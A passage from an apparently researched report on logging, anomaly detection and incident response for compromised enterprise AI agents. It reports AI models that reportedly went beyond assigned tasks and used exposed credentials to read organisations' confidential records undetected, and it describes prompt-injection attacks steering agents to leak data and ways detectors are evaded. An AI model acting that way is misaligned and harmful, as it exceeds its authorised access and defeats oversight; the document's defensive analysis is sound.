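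GitHub's audit log does not include prompts that developers send from their own computers. Since July 2026, some large customers have been able to collect prompts, answers and tool calls separately through a preview feature, which an administrator has to turn on (GitHub, *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*, 2026). The company can have GitHub send the records continuously to the company's own storage or request them afterwards, but a request covers only the previous 48 hours.

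GitHub also cuts off the text of any record that exceeds one megabyte. Most prompts are far shorter, but a coding agent may send the model several long files at once, and a planted instruction could be in the part that GitHub cut.

Atlassian logs the tool, the action and the user for each call through its connector. It could not log the employee's prompt if the agent came from another supplier, because the connector receives only the agent's call. The employee's company would have to get the prompt from that supplier.

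After a breach, a company can do some of the most urgent work with metadata alone. It can use the list of files an agent opened to decide which passwords to replace and which customers to warn. But metadata may overstate the loss. If a compromised agent searched 200 emails and sent the attacker one login code, the metadata may show 200 opened emails and one outgoing message. Without the text of the outgoing message, a cautious company has to treat all 200 emails as stolen.

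The text matters most when an investigator has to explain why the agent acted. In an attack like EchoLeak, a list of opened items might include the malicious email among many harmless ones, and the investigator would still have to work out which one influenced the agent.

### Why reads are harder to trace than changes

A change usually leaves evidence outside the audit log. An altered ticket has a history, a code repository keeps its past versions, and a sent email is in the recipient's mailbox. But an attacker can steal data just by reading it, which leaves the file unchanged, so a log entry may be the only evidence.

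There are also far more reads than prompts. If 300 employees each make 20 requests a day and the agent opens 50 items per request, there are 6,000 prompts and 300,000 reads a day. Many of those reads are of irrelevant items that the agent never uses in its answer.

GitHub's ordinary audit log includes administrative events, such as a new member or a changed permission. API requests to a company's private repositories appear only if the company turns on streaming for them, according to GitHub's *Audit log streaming of API requests is generally available* (2025). Requests to public repositories do not appear even then. A company that never turned on this setting could find out who gave an agent access to a repository but might have no record of which files the agent fetched.

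Atlassian's logging depends on the customer's plan. According to Atlassian's *What activities does the audit log include?*, the log covers ordinary user activity in Jira and Confluence only for customers with Cloud Enterprise or Guard Premium, two of the company's most comprehensive plans. Customers can get a log of administrators' changes with a cheaper combination of plans. Cloud Enterprise and Guard Premium also log what other companies' applications do in Jira and Confluence, including whether an application acted for itself or on behalf of a user (Atlassian announced this for February 2025).

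By contrast, the same documentation lists records of calls through Atlassian's connector, and of the use of its assistant Rovo, as available on all plans. A customer on a basic plan could therefore have a better record of what an agent did through the connector than of what an employee did in a browser. The connector record would not cover an attacker who used a stolen password to open Confluence directly.

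Google has added records of what Gemini reads in stages. Since June 2024, the Google Drive log has recorded each file that Gemini opens to answer a question, according to Google (2024). Gmail had no equivalent until September 2025, when Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced entries for messages that Gemini reads on a user's behalf. For about 15 months, administrators could therefore trace Gemini's use of files more fully than its use of email. The Gmail entries are available only with certain licences.

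Microsoft's Copilot audit record includes the files, emails and other items that the assistant opened, and comes with Microsoft's standard audit service at no extra charge. In theory, this makes it one of the fuller records of what an agent has read.

### How long records last

Vendors delete most of these records after a fixed period. The figures in the table come from Google's *Data retention and lag times*, GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*, Atlassian's *View audit log activities* and, for Microsoft, *Control 3.1*, a guide to Copilot logging that includes advice for financial firms.

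| Vendor | Usual period | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, premium audit service | One year for mail and file records | 180 days by default for Copilot records |
| Google | Six months for most logs | 30 days for the email log search |
| GitHub | 180 days | Seven days for Git events, such as copying a repository or uploading changes |
| Atlassian, with a Guard subscription | Up to one year | An export covers only the last 180 days and 10,000 activities, according to Atlassian's *Export audit log* |

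Microsoft's premium service does not keep every type of record for a year by default. After seven months, a company paying for it would still have its email records but not the Copilot records that connect those emails to an agent, unless it had set a longer retention period.

GitHub keeps records of copied repositories for seven days, but intruders can stay for months. The Drift attackers were in Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. If a company in that position had started looking on 28 August, soon after the thefts became public, it would have found most events back to 1 March, because GitHub keeps them for 180 days by default. Its record of copied repositories would have begun on 21 August, two months after the intruders had left. The company could have avoided this gap by sending its log to its own storage as events happened, which GitHub recommends for long-term records.

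Google's administrators cannot extend the retention periods, but they also cannot delete entries, which protects the log from a dishonest administrator or an attacker who has stolen an administrator's login.

Companies sometimes pay for better logs only after they need them, but Atlassian warns that upgrading a plan does not recover earlier events. Its documentation is inconsistent about what is logged for customers on the cheapest plans. One page says that organisation-level logs store no events without a Guard subscription or an Enterprise plan, while others say that calls through the connector are logged for everyone. A customer on a basic plan would be wise to check its own log before relying on either statement.

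Microsoft charges extra to log how employees use AI applications from other companies. The price depends on the number of records, and logging begins only after the customer enables billing. A company that uses a Microsoft assistant and one from another supplier may therefore have a detailed record of the first and nothing in Microsoft's log about the second.

### Entries that never appeared

Logs can also omit events they should record. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft 365 Copilot could open files without leaving an audit log entry until Microsoft fixed the fault on 17 August 2025, reportedly without telling customers. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Copilot Studio did not record four kinds of administrative changes to agents, and that two of them were still logged inconsistently in March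 2026, after an initial fix.

Datadog sells security monitoring, and Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the later problem, but Microsoft confirmed the original one and rated it important. Neither case shows that an attacker exploited the missing entries. Because of such gaps, however, a customer who finds no record of an agent opening a file cannot be sure that the agent didn't open it. Customers who did not know about the Copilot fault may have given auditors or courts incomplete lists of accessed files.

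Weaker evidence suggests similar problems elsewhere. Google warns that its logs might, in rare cases, omit an event. An open request on Atlassian's tracker, *Rovo Audit log*, says that the log does not consistently capture Rovo use. Only one other person had voted for the request, so the problem may affect only a few customers, or few may have looked for it.

A company can test for such a gap by having an agent open a harmless file and checking whether the expected log entry appears. Datadog found the Copilot Studio fault similarly, by comparing the log with Microsoft's list of what it should contain. The test needs repeating, because the Copilot Studio entries reappeared after the fix and then became unreliable again.

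### What surviving logs have revealed

Logs have been good enough to reconstruct some major thefts. Cloudflare and other Drift victims could look up which records the attackers had requested because, as Larsen and colleagues found, deleting the export jobs did not affect Salesforce's underlying logs.

A log also exposed the theft of US government email in 2023, which did not involve an AI agent. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel set up to investigate major cyber incidents. A group linked to China had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to create access tokens that Microsoft's mail service accepted as genuine. With these tokens, the group opened the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including those of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador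 to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department's security team noticed unusual access to its mail on 15 June 2023, a month after the intrusion began. It had paid for a premium licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of each time a person or program opened messages, and had written its own alert from it. The alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft then found 21 other affected organisations.

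Few if any of the other victims had bought the same licence, and without it even excellent security staff could not have found the theft this way. The intruders were discovered through the record of what they read. They used tokens that the service accepted, much as a thief with an agent's stolen token would, so there was no failed login or broken software to attract attention.

The Board also heard that few organisations analysed the MailItemsAccessed log in detail because it was so large, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. This is testimony to an inquiry about email in 2023, not a survey of how companies monitor agents today, but an agent that opens thousands of messages a day makes the same log larger and harder to analyse.

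The investigation also shows that missing logs can leave a breach unexplained. Microsoft considered 46 explanations for how the group had obtained the key, including an insider and a quantum computer. Nine months later it still did not know, and the Board found that Microsoft lacked the logs or other evidence to determine how or when the theft had happened. Microsoft could cancel the stolen key but could not be certain that it had closed the route the group used to get it.

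### Privacy and cost

Employees have good reason to object to a permanent record of everything they ask an agent, since they may ask it to draft a complaint about a manager or check how much sick leave they have left. If the employer can search every prompt, some employees will avoid the agent for the tasks where they need help, or use a private account that the company cannot monitor.

A full log is also a target because it gathers text from code, email and project tools in one place. Saved transcripts of coding agents have already exposed passwords. Someone who stole a company's log of prompts and answers could get a summary of its most important work without compromising an agent.

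These objections apply much more to the text than to the metadata. A log entry showing that an agent opened a particular file reveals something about the employee's work, but far less than the conversation around it. Atlassian nevertheless lets administrators keep page titles and ticket identifiers out of its log, according to its *In-app data settings*. *In-app data settings* suggests that they may want to exclude sensitive content because customers cannot choose the region where Atlassian stores the log. An investigator may then be able to see that an agent opened a page but not which one.

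Cost is a more serious obstacle to logging reads. In the example of 300 employees, the 300,000 daily reads would produce about 54 million entries in 180 days. The company would have to pay for both storage and someone's time to analyse the entries. For a small company with little confidential data, a complete log that nobody reads may be a poor use of money.

The Board said cloud providers should include a minimum level of logging at no extra charge. Customers might still pay for it through higher prices, but providers already run the systems, can log events for all customers at once, and know better than customers which records an investigation will need. Customers also tend to undervalue logs until they have had a breach, when it is too late to buy the missing entries.

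A reasonable compromise is to record every item an agent opens, along with the names of the agent and the employee, and to keep the text of prompts and answers for a shorter time with tighter access controls. Thirty days of retention would be too short for many past intrusions. The State Department took a month to notice the 2023 intrusion. Ninety days would have covered that case and the thefts from Drift's customers, but not the months the attackers had already spent in Salesloft's code.

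## How well anomaly detection finds a compromised agent

A company whose agents open hundreds of thousands of items a day cannot have people read every log entry, but it can use anomaly detection, software that raises an alert when activity departs from a learned or stated pattern of normal use. A detector has a fair chance of catching a thief who uses an agent's token in ways the agent never did. An attacker who steers the agent itself is harder to detect. In both cases, attacks are so rare that most alerts may be false even if the detector is accurate.

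### How a detector learns normal use

A detector needs a baseline, a description of what each account usually does. Over four weeks, a detector might record that Clerk, the invented agent that works for Dana, opens 250 to 350 items a day in three projects and emails only colleagues. It can then raise an alert when Clerk does something new, such as opening a page in a fourth project, or when a daily count is far outside its usual range, such as 900 items opened.

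*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes three other methods. The first compares hours of activity by the number of actions, refusals and destinations in each. The second learns the usual order of an account's actions, and the third learns which accounts and systems normally interact. According to the paper, only detection based on behaviour can reveal an attack that uses legitimate tools and valid credentials.

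Someone also has to decide how unusual an action must be to trigger an alert. A lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. A new agent has no history to compare with. If an attacker is already using the agent while the detector is learning its normal behavior, the detector may learn to treat the attacker's actions as normal.

Planted text led Clerk to open a confidential page in another project and email part of it to an outsider. A detector would probably have raised an alert if Clerk had never done either before. But if Dana often has Clerk look things up in other projects and write to customers, the theft would look like ordinary work.

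### Why an agent is hard to judge

A compromised agent uses valid credentials, so there is no failed login. Its tasks also vary. Clerk may summarise one project on Monday and read three years of correspondence on Tuesday because Dana is preparing for a negotiation. An employee who opened 300 documents in a minute would look suspicious, but an agent may do that whenever someone asks it a broad question.

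The destination of the data may not help detect a compromise either, because agents send data to mail services, code hosts and model providers all day with the company's approval. In the GitLost demonstration, the agent leaked a private file through a comment on GitHub, where it was supposed to post comments.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company computers, compares an AI agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script and made connections in the same pattern. Only the service they contacted differed, so a detector that ignored the service's identity had to flag both or neither. The study argues that behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent's actions are authorised, because the agent normally does what its user asked, with the user's rights. An agent steered by an attacker has the same rights and may contact the same services as an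 uncompromised one.

Checking each action separately can miss an attack made of permitted steps. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a price list and to email a customer, but the company would not want it to email the price list to the customer. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a monitor therefore has to judge the whole sequence of actions, and that permitted steps can combine into something the company doesn't want even without an attacker.

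Some attacks leave no sign in the record of an agent's steps. *AgentBouncer* (2026) reports tests of several defences for coding agents. One that compared the agent's tool calls with its plan missed attacks through malicious tools and tampered repositories, which left no such sign. Another stopped far more attacks, but only by refusing most tool calls. Even with no attack under way, about 72% of calls failed and the agent could not make progress.

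### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 50 are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious actions and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise about 50 true alerts and 1,000 false ones a day, so fewer than 5% of its alerts would be real.

The argument is much older than AI agents. Axelsson (1999) showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits what an intrusion detector can achieve. The base rate is the share of activity that is malicious, and the fallacy is judging a detector by its accuracy while ignoring how low that share is.

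If *p* is the share of actions that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags, then:

share of alerts that are real = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

In the example, *p* is 0.00005, *d* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.001, which gives 4.7%. Catching every malicious action would raise this only to 4.8%. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more.

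| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 4.7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 33% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 83% |

For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 20,000.

A security team would struggle with 1,050 alerts a day from one detector. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic study of AI in security work, puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day from all sources and the largest at nearly 1,000. Other reported figures are far higher. Analysts who have found nothing in the last 20 alerts are also likely to look less carefully at the next one.

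A company can reduce the work of checking alerts by judging whole sessions instead of single actions. Suppose the million actions belong to 20,000 sessions of 50 actions each, and all 50 malicious actions happen in one session. With the same error rates, the detector would raise about 20 false alerts a day, plus the true one. The share of alerts that are real is no better, but a small team can check 21 sessions. An attacker who spread the theft over many sessions would be harder to detect this way.

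A company can also choose a detector that rarely raises an alert, but that detector may miss most attacks. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) tested two ordinary security products on computer logs that involved no AI agents. Of 51 anomalous scenarios, one product caught 16 and the other caught 13. Each was also tested on 24 normal scenarios, and together they raised one false alarm. A language model from Meta caught 45 of the anomalous scenarios but wrongly flagged two of the 24 normal ones, or 8%, a rate that would produce far too many false alarms at a million actions a day.

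### Tests on recorded agent activity

Researchers have also tested detectors on recorded agent runs, some normal and some compromised. In *Skynet*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector only on normal runs. The detector groups these runs into 150 typical patterns and flags any run that is too far from all of them. It caught 89% of 808 runs that contained attacks or other failures, and wrongly flagged five of 562 normal runs. It caught only 74% of the runs with indirect prompt injection, because those looked most like normal work.

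These results may be too favourable, because the normal runs came from simulated household, science and shopping tasks, while the attacks and failures came from other collections. The detector may therefore have partly learned to tell the collections apart. Zhang and colleagues also tested *TraceAegis* (2025), an earlier detector that compares an agent's steps with learned patterns of its normal behaviour. It caught 96% of the anomalies in one collection but only 35% in a broader one called ATBench.

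Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on the text that passed between agents and their tools in both normal and attacked sessions. In the main dataset, RAS-Eval, the attacker had altered what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both. The detector with the fewest false alarms there caught 93% of attacks, but the same method did much worse on ATBench, where sessions were shorter and the attacks subtler. Another of Zavrak's detectors caught just 37% of the attacks that altered only what the agent sent, such as by replacing one file name with another. Zavrak also cites *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026), in which a detector wrongly flagged two-thirds of harmless activity.

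*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examines how detectors perform when attacks are rare. In eleven earlier evaluations, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, far more than any company should expect. The researchers trained their own detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions in email, banking, web, coding and medical work. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request.

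The last column of the table applies each false alarm rate to a company with 20,000 normal sessions a day.

| Detector | Test data | Compromised sessions caught | Normal sessions wrongly flagged | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three collections combined | 89% | 0.9% | about 180 |
| *TraceAegis*, tested by Zhang and colleagues | ATBench | 35% | 3.4% | about 680 |
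| Zavrak | RAS-Eval | 93% | 7% | about 1,400 |
| Zavrak | ATBench | 64% | 27% | about 5,500 |
| Abbasi and colleagues, based on tools used and general behaviour | AgentDrift | 77% | 19% | about 3,800 |
| Abbasi and colleagues, also using the order of actions | AgentDrift | 68% | 4.5% | about 900 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 4% | about 760 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | about 6,300 |

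The data and attacks differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. But even at the lowest false alarm rate, a company would receive more alerts a day than the median security team now receives from all its tools combined.

Abbasi and colleagues calculated that if one session in 50 were compromised, the detector based on tools and general behaviour would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If one session in 1,000 were compromised, only about one alert in 250 would be real. The number of false alerts also depended on the mix of normal sessions, since the detector wrongly flagged 12% of plain ones but 39% of those that were hard to tell from attacks. A company whose agents do unusual but legitimate work could therefore see several times as many false alerts as one whose agents do routine work.

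New tools can make a trained detector unreliable. When the researchers hid the names of all the tools that the detectors had learned, false alarms rose from 19% to 66% for the first detector and from 4.5% to 74% for the one that also used the order of actions. A company does something similar on a smaller scale each time it adds a connector. Hiding some names during training is a partial remedy, and a version of the second detector trained this way kept its false alarms between 5% and 7%.

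None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing on AgentDojo, a collection of recorded runs by real models in office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either dataset, still separated compromised runs from normal ones. This result may slightly overstate its ability, because Meta had already used AgentDojo to evaluate it. Still, checking whether an action serves the user's request seems to work better in new settings than learning to recognize one set of attacks. This check requires a record of what the user asked, which many audit logs leave out.

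Attackers can also adapt to avoid a detector, but only one of the eleven earlier evaluations tested this. When Abbasi and colleagues changed one surface feature that an attacker controls, the share of attacks their first detector caught fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the altered attacks would still have worked on an agent. Even so, a detector's score against attackers who do not know about it is a poor guide to how well it would work against attackers who do.

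### Detectors in use at companies

*ADR* (2026) reports on a detector that watches enterprise agents in everyday use. Two automated stages screened the sessions before passing some to analysts, who judged 34% of those they received to be true detections, 17% real but harmless, and 49% false alarms. The harmless ones came mostly from the company's own security testers. Many false alarms came from agents reading large collections of code, which is normal work for a coding agent but also what an attacker stealing code would do.

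A third is far better than the 5% in the base-rate example, partly because the true detections were mostly exposed credentials, which are much more common than attacks. Finding a password in an agent's session is useful, but it does not necessarily reveal an intruder. The figures also don't cover attacks that the detector missed.

Microsoft has a better result from a detector that is not specific to agents. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers in 208 organisations graded 1,088 of the detector's alerts and judged 80% correct. The detector looks for missing pieces of incidents that are already under investigation, and it raised an alert in 15% of them. Attacks are much more common in such incidents than in ordinary activity, so the base-rate problem is milder. This suggests that a detector too noisy to use on its own could still be useful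 for examining an agent's sessions after something else has raised suspicion.

### Decoys

A company can avoid much of the difficulty of defining normal use by giving an agent a fake tool that no legitimate task requires. If the agent uses the tool, someone has probably steered the agent. *AgentShield* (2026) tested a system of such decoys, which caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. The system raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs on GPT-4o-mini.

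These are the best results in any of the studies, although both models are now old and the sample is small. Even with no false alarms in 485 runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or 120 false alerts a day at 20,000 sessions a day. Decoys among an agent's tools also don't detect an attacker who steals the agent's token and uses it without going through the agent.

### Monitoring and privacy

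Detectors often need to read confidential text. When Zavrak's detector was given only which tools an agent used and how long the responses were, it ranked an attacked session above a normal one 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the text, it did so 92% of the time. Without the text, Abbasi and colleagues' detectors scored up to 94% on AgentDrift but did no better than guessing on the second collection. A company that keeps only metadata to protect its employees' privacy may therefore give up much of its ability to detect a steered agent.

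Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) states that stolen enterprise credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a thief's requests look ordinary one at a time. Signs of abnormal behaviour may appear only across many sessions and accounts, so Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, starting with its model Claude Fable 5.

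Many customers, especially in regulated industries, had relied on an arrangement under which Anthropic kept no data. Some face legal limits on who may see privileged documents or drug safety reports. According to Help Net Security, they objected to who would do the review, not to the review itself.

Under Anthropic's new design, a customer can keep the data in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of misuse, including stolen credentials, and sends alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate them. No Anthropic employee has to read the data. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

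The design addresses the privacy conflict more directly than shorter retention would, because the customer keeps and controls the evidence. Anthropic's announcement includes no detection or false alarm rates, so it is unclear how well the system detects compromised agents. The customer's staff also have to deal with the false alarms. The system monitors only traffic to Anthropic's models, so it would miss a thief who used an agent's stolen mailbox token without going through the model.

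### Intrusions that no victim noticed

CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, reported in Advisory CIAD-2026-0049, dated 15 October 2026, that several AI providers had told it their models had entered the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The models had gone beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal and confidential data.

None of the affected organisations detected the access. In every disclosed case, the AI provider found it in an internal review and reported it. The agents had used exposed credentials, including some in public code repositories, and cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. In some cases they found and used the same credential in separate operations, so the organisation had more than one chance to notice. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) says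 that "most" of the targeted companies were unaware, but the advisory states that none had detected the access.

These agents came from outside and were not hijacked company agents, so the cases do not measure how well companies detect a compromised enterprise agent. The cases are better evidence that an intruder with valid credentials can read confidential data without triggering an alert that anyone acts on. CERT-In does not say how many organisations were affected or what monitoring they had, and some may have had none. The advisory may also leave out organisations that noticed such an agent and blocked it.

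Rajesh Chhabra of the security firm Acronis told Business Standard that misusing credentials or unnecessary permissions gives easy access to information without raising an alarm. Ganesh Iyer of Trellix advised companies to ask vendors for concrete evidence that their products can identify misuse of a valid credential. Both firms sell security products, but Iyer's advice is good. Few published studies of agent detectors provide such evidence, because they mostly test whether detectors catch attackers steering the agent rather than attackers using stolen tokens.

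The advisory also describes a separate campaign by financially motivated criminals using publicly available AI attack tools. These tools cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours. At that speed, an alert left in a queue overnight would come too late to prevent the damage, though it could still start the investigation.

The detectors that Zavrak and Abbasi and colleagues tested are also slow, because they evaluate a session only after it has finished. Zhang and colleagues' detector can score each step as the agent works, in about a tenth of a second or less on average. That is fast enough for an alert to be useful during an attack, if the company has someone ready to respond or lets the software stop the agent. Automatic stopping makes false alarms more disruptive, since each one interrupts an employee's work.

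### Whether a narrow agent is easier to watch

An agent with one job may be easier to watch than a person. Employees travel, change roles and work at odd hours, while a sales chat agent passes the same kind of record to the same system from the same servers every day. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) also describes agents as more predictable than people in some respects, because they follow programmed objectives, but warns that they make more sophisticated evasion possible.

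The Drift thefts support the argument. Larsen and colleagues published 20 network addresses the attackers had used. Eighteen were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, and the other two belonged to cloud hosting companies. Drift's chat agent had no obvious reason to contact Salesforce through Tor. The attackers' software also identified itself to Salesforce by unusual names, one of which described a tool for fetching data from multiple organisations. A simple rule that compared each connection with Drift's usual addresses and software could have raised an alert without machine learning.

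However, the thefts continued for at least ten days, and Google, Salesforce and Salesloft had to notify affected organisations. Some victims may have noticed earlier, but the signs were not enough to stop the campaign. Google published the list only after the thefts had stopped. More careful attackers could also have used an ordinary cloud address and copied the name of Drift's own software.

These signs would not appear if an attacker steered the agent, because its requests would come from the usual servers and software. Misuse is still easier to detect when the agent has a narrow job, since a sales agent that suddenly asks for source code is suspicious wherever the request comes from. But an agent that handles code, email and project plans for a whole department makes few requests that are obviously out of place. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they described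 normal use with a single pattern instead of 150, the share of anomalies their detector caught fell from about 95% to 66%, because legitimate agent work takes many different forms.

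## Containing the damage

After a compromise, a company can cancel tokens, replace secrets and restore altered code, often within days, but it can't erase what the attacker has learned. A competitor who has read the company's roadmap, for example, will still know what it says. Most of the response therefore prevents further harm, and the surest way to limit what an attacker learns is to limit beforehand what the agent can read.

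### What a company can undo

| What the attacker did | What the company can do | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Stole an access token | Cancel it | The loss of anything copied while it worked |
| Read a secret | Replace it | Whatever the attacker opened with it first |
| Altered source code | Restore an earlier version | Harm to customers who installed the altered one |
| Closed a ticket about a flaw | Reopen it | The delay in fixing the flaw |
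| Sent an email in an employee's name | Warn the recipient | Often, a payment the recipient has already made |
| Read a roadmap or a negotiating limit | Change the plan | The cost of changing it |
| Read a design or personal data | Very little | Nearly all of the loss |

A company can sometimes limit the damage from a leaked plan by changing the plan. It can move a launch if the date has leaked, or walk away from a purchase if its highest price has leaked. Both are expensive, and the company may not know whether anyone intended to use the information. This remedy doesn't work for information the company can't change, such as a finished design or an employee's medical history.

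OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, suggests judging an agent by the most serious thing it can do before someone else has to make a decision. Its example is an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent cannot send a harmful one on its own, but it has already read the cases.

### Stopping the agent and cancelling its tokens

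The first step is to stop the agent's running tasks and prevent new ones from starting. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to be able to do this immediately, if necessary by cutting the agent's access to the network and to its model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Before wiping the agent's machine, staff should save its memory and transcripts, which may hold the only copy of the text the attacker planted.

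Stopping the agent does not cancel its tokens, so it does not stop an attacker who has copied one and is using it directly. OpenAI treats stopping an agent and cancelling its tokens as separate operations, because a token already issued to another service may still work after the task ends, and cancelling a token does not necessarily stop work in progress. Context.ai's stolen tokens still worked after its product had shut down.

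The company has to cancel the agent's access in each connected service and check that the service now refuses the old token. It needs a list of those services, which may be hard to compile if employees connected the agent themselves. A supplier or service may cancel tokens for all its customers, as Salesloft and Salesforce did after the Drift thefts, but the attacker may have finished by then.

### Replacing secrets and checking changes

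After cancelling the agent's tokens, the company should replace every secret the agent could reach, including those in tickets, chats, old versions of code and the agent's own transcripts. If the tokens still work, the attacker may be able to read the new secrets. Staff should also avoid discussing the response in any mailbox or project space the attacker may still be able to open.

An agent with access to hundreds of repositories may be able to reach thousands of secrets. The most urgent to replace are those that give access to live systems or let someone publish software. Some will belong to customers, who must replace their own. Missing even one secret can undo much of this work. The attacker at Klue used an old, previously stolen token, and CERT-In described AI models that used the same exposed credential in separate operations.

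The company then checks what the agent changed. It can compare the code with a trusted copy and rebuild any software released since the compromise began. It also has to look for new user accounts and automated jobs, such as those the attackers added at Salesloft, and for mail forwarding rules and wrongly closed tickets.

Any text the agent reads, including tickets and its own memory, also needs checking, because a malicious instruction left there could hijack the agent again when it restarts. Rebuilding the agent from a trusted copy is safer than cleaning it. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, a summary of advice from Nvidia's security testers, recommends destroying an agent's working environment after each task or replacing it on a schedule, because old environments collect scripts, tokens and confidential files.

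The US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a similar sequence in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices include collecting evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, verifying containment before an agent resumes work, and notifying affected parties and the government. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, although companies that deploy such agents may use them too. The document defines incidents as cases in which no attacker directed the agent, so it applies to a hijacked office agent only by analogy.

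### Establishing what the attacker read

The last step, working out what the attacker took, takes the longest and determines whom the company has to warn. If the logs show which items the agent opened, the company can go through that list. Without logs, it cannot tell which files the attacker read, so it has to assume the attacker took everything the agent could reach during the period when the attacker may have had access.

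In the earlier invented example, a shared agent could read 750 items, including 300 mailboxes. If reliable logs showed that the attacker had opened 12 mailboxes, the company would search those 12 for passwords, contracts and personal data. Without such logs, it would search all 300, even if the attacker had taken no more, and might have to warn everyone whose confidential information it found there.

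A company can assume that data was stolen in order to protect people, but the assumption is not evidence of theft. The company can tell customers that an attacker could have read their data and that it has no records showing whether this happened. Such a warning is useful if customers can replace a password or watch for fraud, but customers who receive many vague warnings may stop acting on them.

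Laws on notifying regulators differ in what triggers a report and how soon it is due, and a deadline may arrive before the investigation ends. A company with good logs can report a figure for the loss and explain how it got there. Without them, it may have to report the largest plausible loss and correct it later, or give a lower figure that it cannot defend.

Other evidence can sometimes narrow what the company has to assume about the compromise. A token issued on 1 June could not have been used before that date, and a connector that never had access to the legal department's files could not have opened them. Limits set before the compromise therefore also reduce how much the company has to assume afterwards.

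### Narrower permissions

Narrower permissions limit the losses a company cannot reverse. If the company in the example removed all 300 mailboxes from its shared agent's reach, the most an attacker could read through the agent would fall from 750 items to 450. This protection works against both stolen tokens and planted instructions.

The evidence for limiting an agent's access is better than for most other measures. In GitLost, the agent could leak a private file only because its credential covered more than one repository. The attackers in the Drift case could open only mailboxes that someone had connected to Drift. Goel repeated the small GPT-5.1 experiment with simple defences, including a list of permitted tools, and found that they substantially reduced unsafe behaviour. However, the test consisted of only 40 laboratory runs, and each defence was chosen to suit the attack.

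Limiting an agent's access makes it less useful. For example, an agent that cannot read the sales team's mail cannot explain why a customer delayed a contract. Someone also has to decide what access each agent needs and revise that decision when the agent's job changes. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards tools the company does not govern. This is a serious objection, since the Vercel breach began when an employee gave an outside product broad access.

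Government advice is much stricter than common practice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-authored with CISA, NSA and agencies from Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Few agents with access to a company's code, email and plans would meet that condition. The agencies do not estimate what a company would give up by following this advice, so it is more useful as a warning about which tasks to start with than as a rule for agents already in use.

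### Short-lived tokens

A token that expires after an hour limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy. This would have helped after the Context.ai breach, but much less against a theft that takes only minutes, like the one at Cloudflare. Short expiry does not stop an attacker who steers the agent, because the agent keeps receiving new tokens.

The benefit of short-lived tokens also depends on how the agent renews its access. Many services issue a longer-lived token for getting new short-lived ones, and an attacker who steals both can keep renewing access. An attacker inside the system that issues the tokens may not need to steal a stored one.

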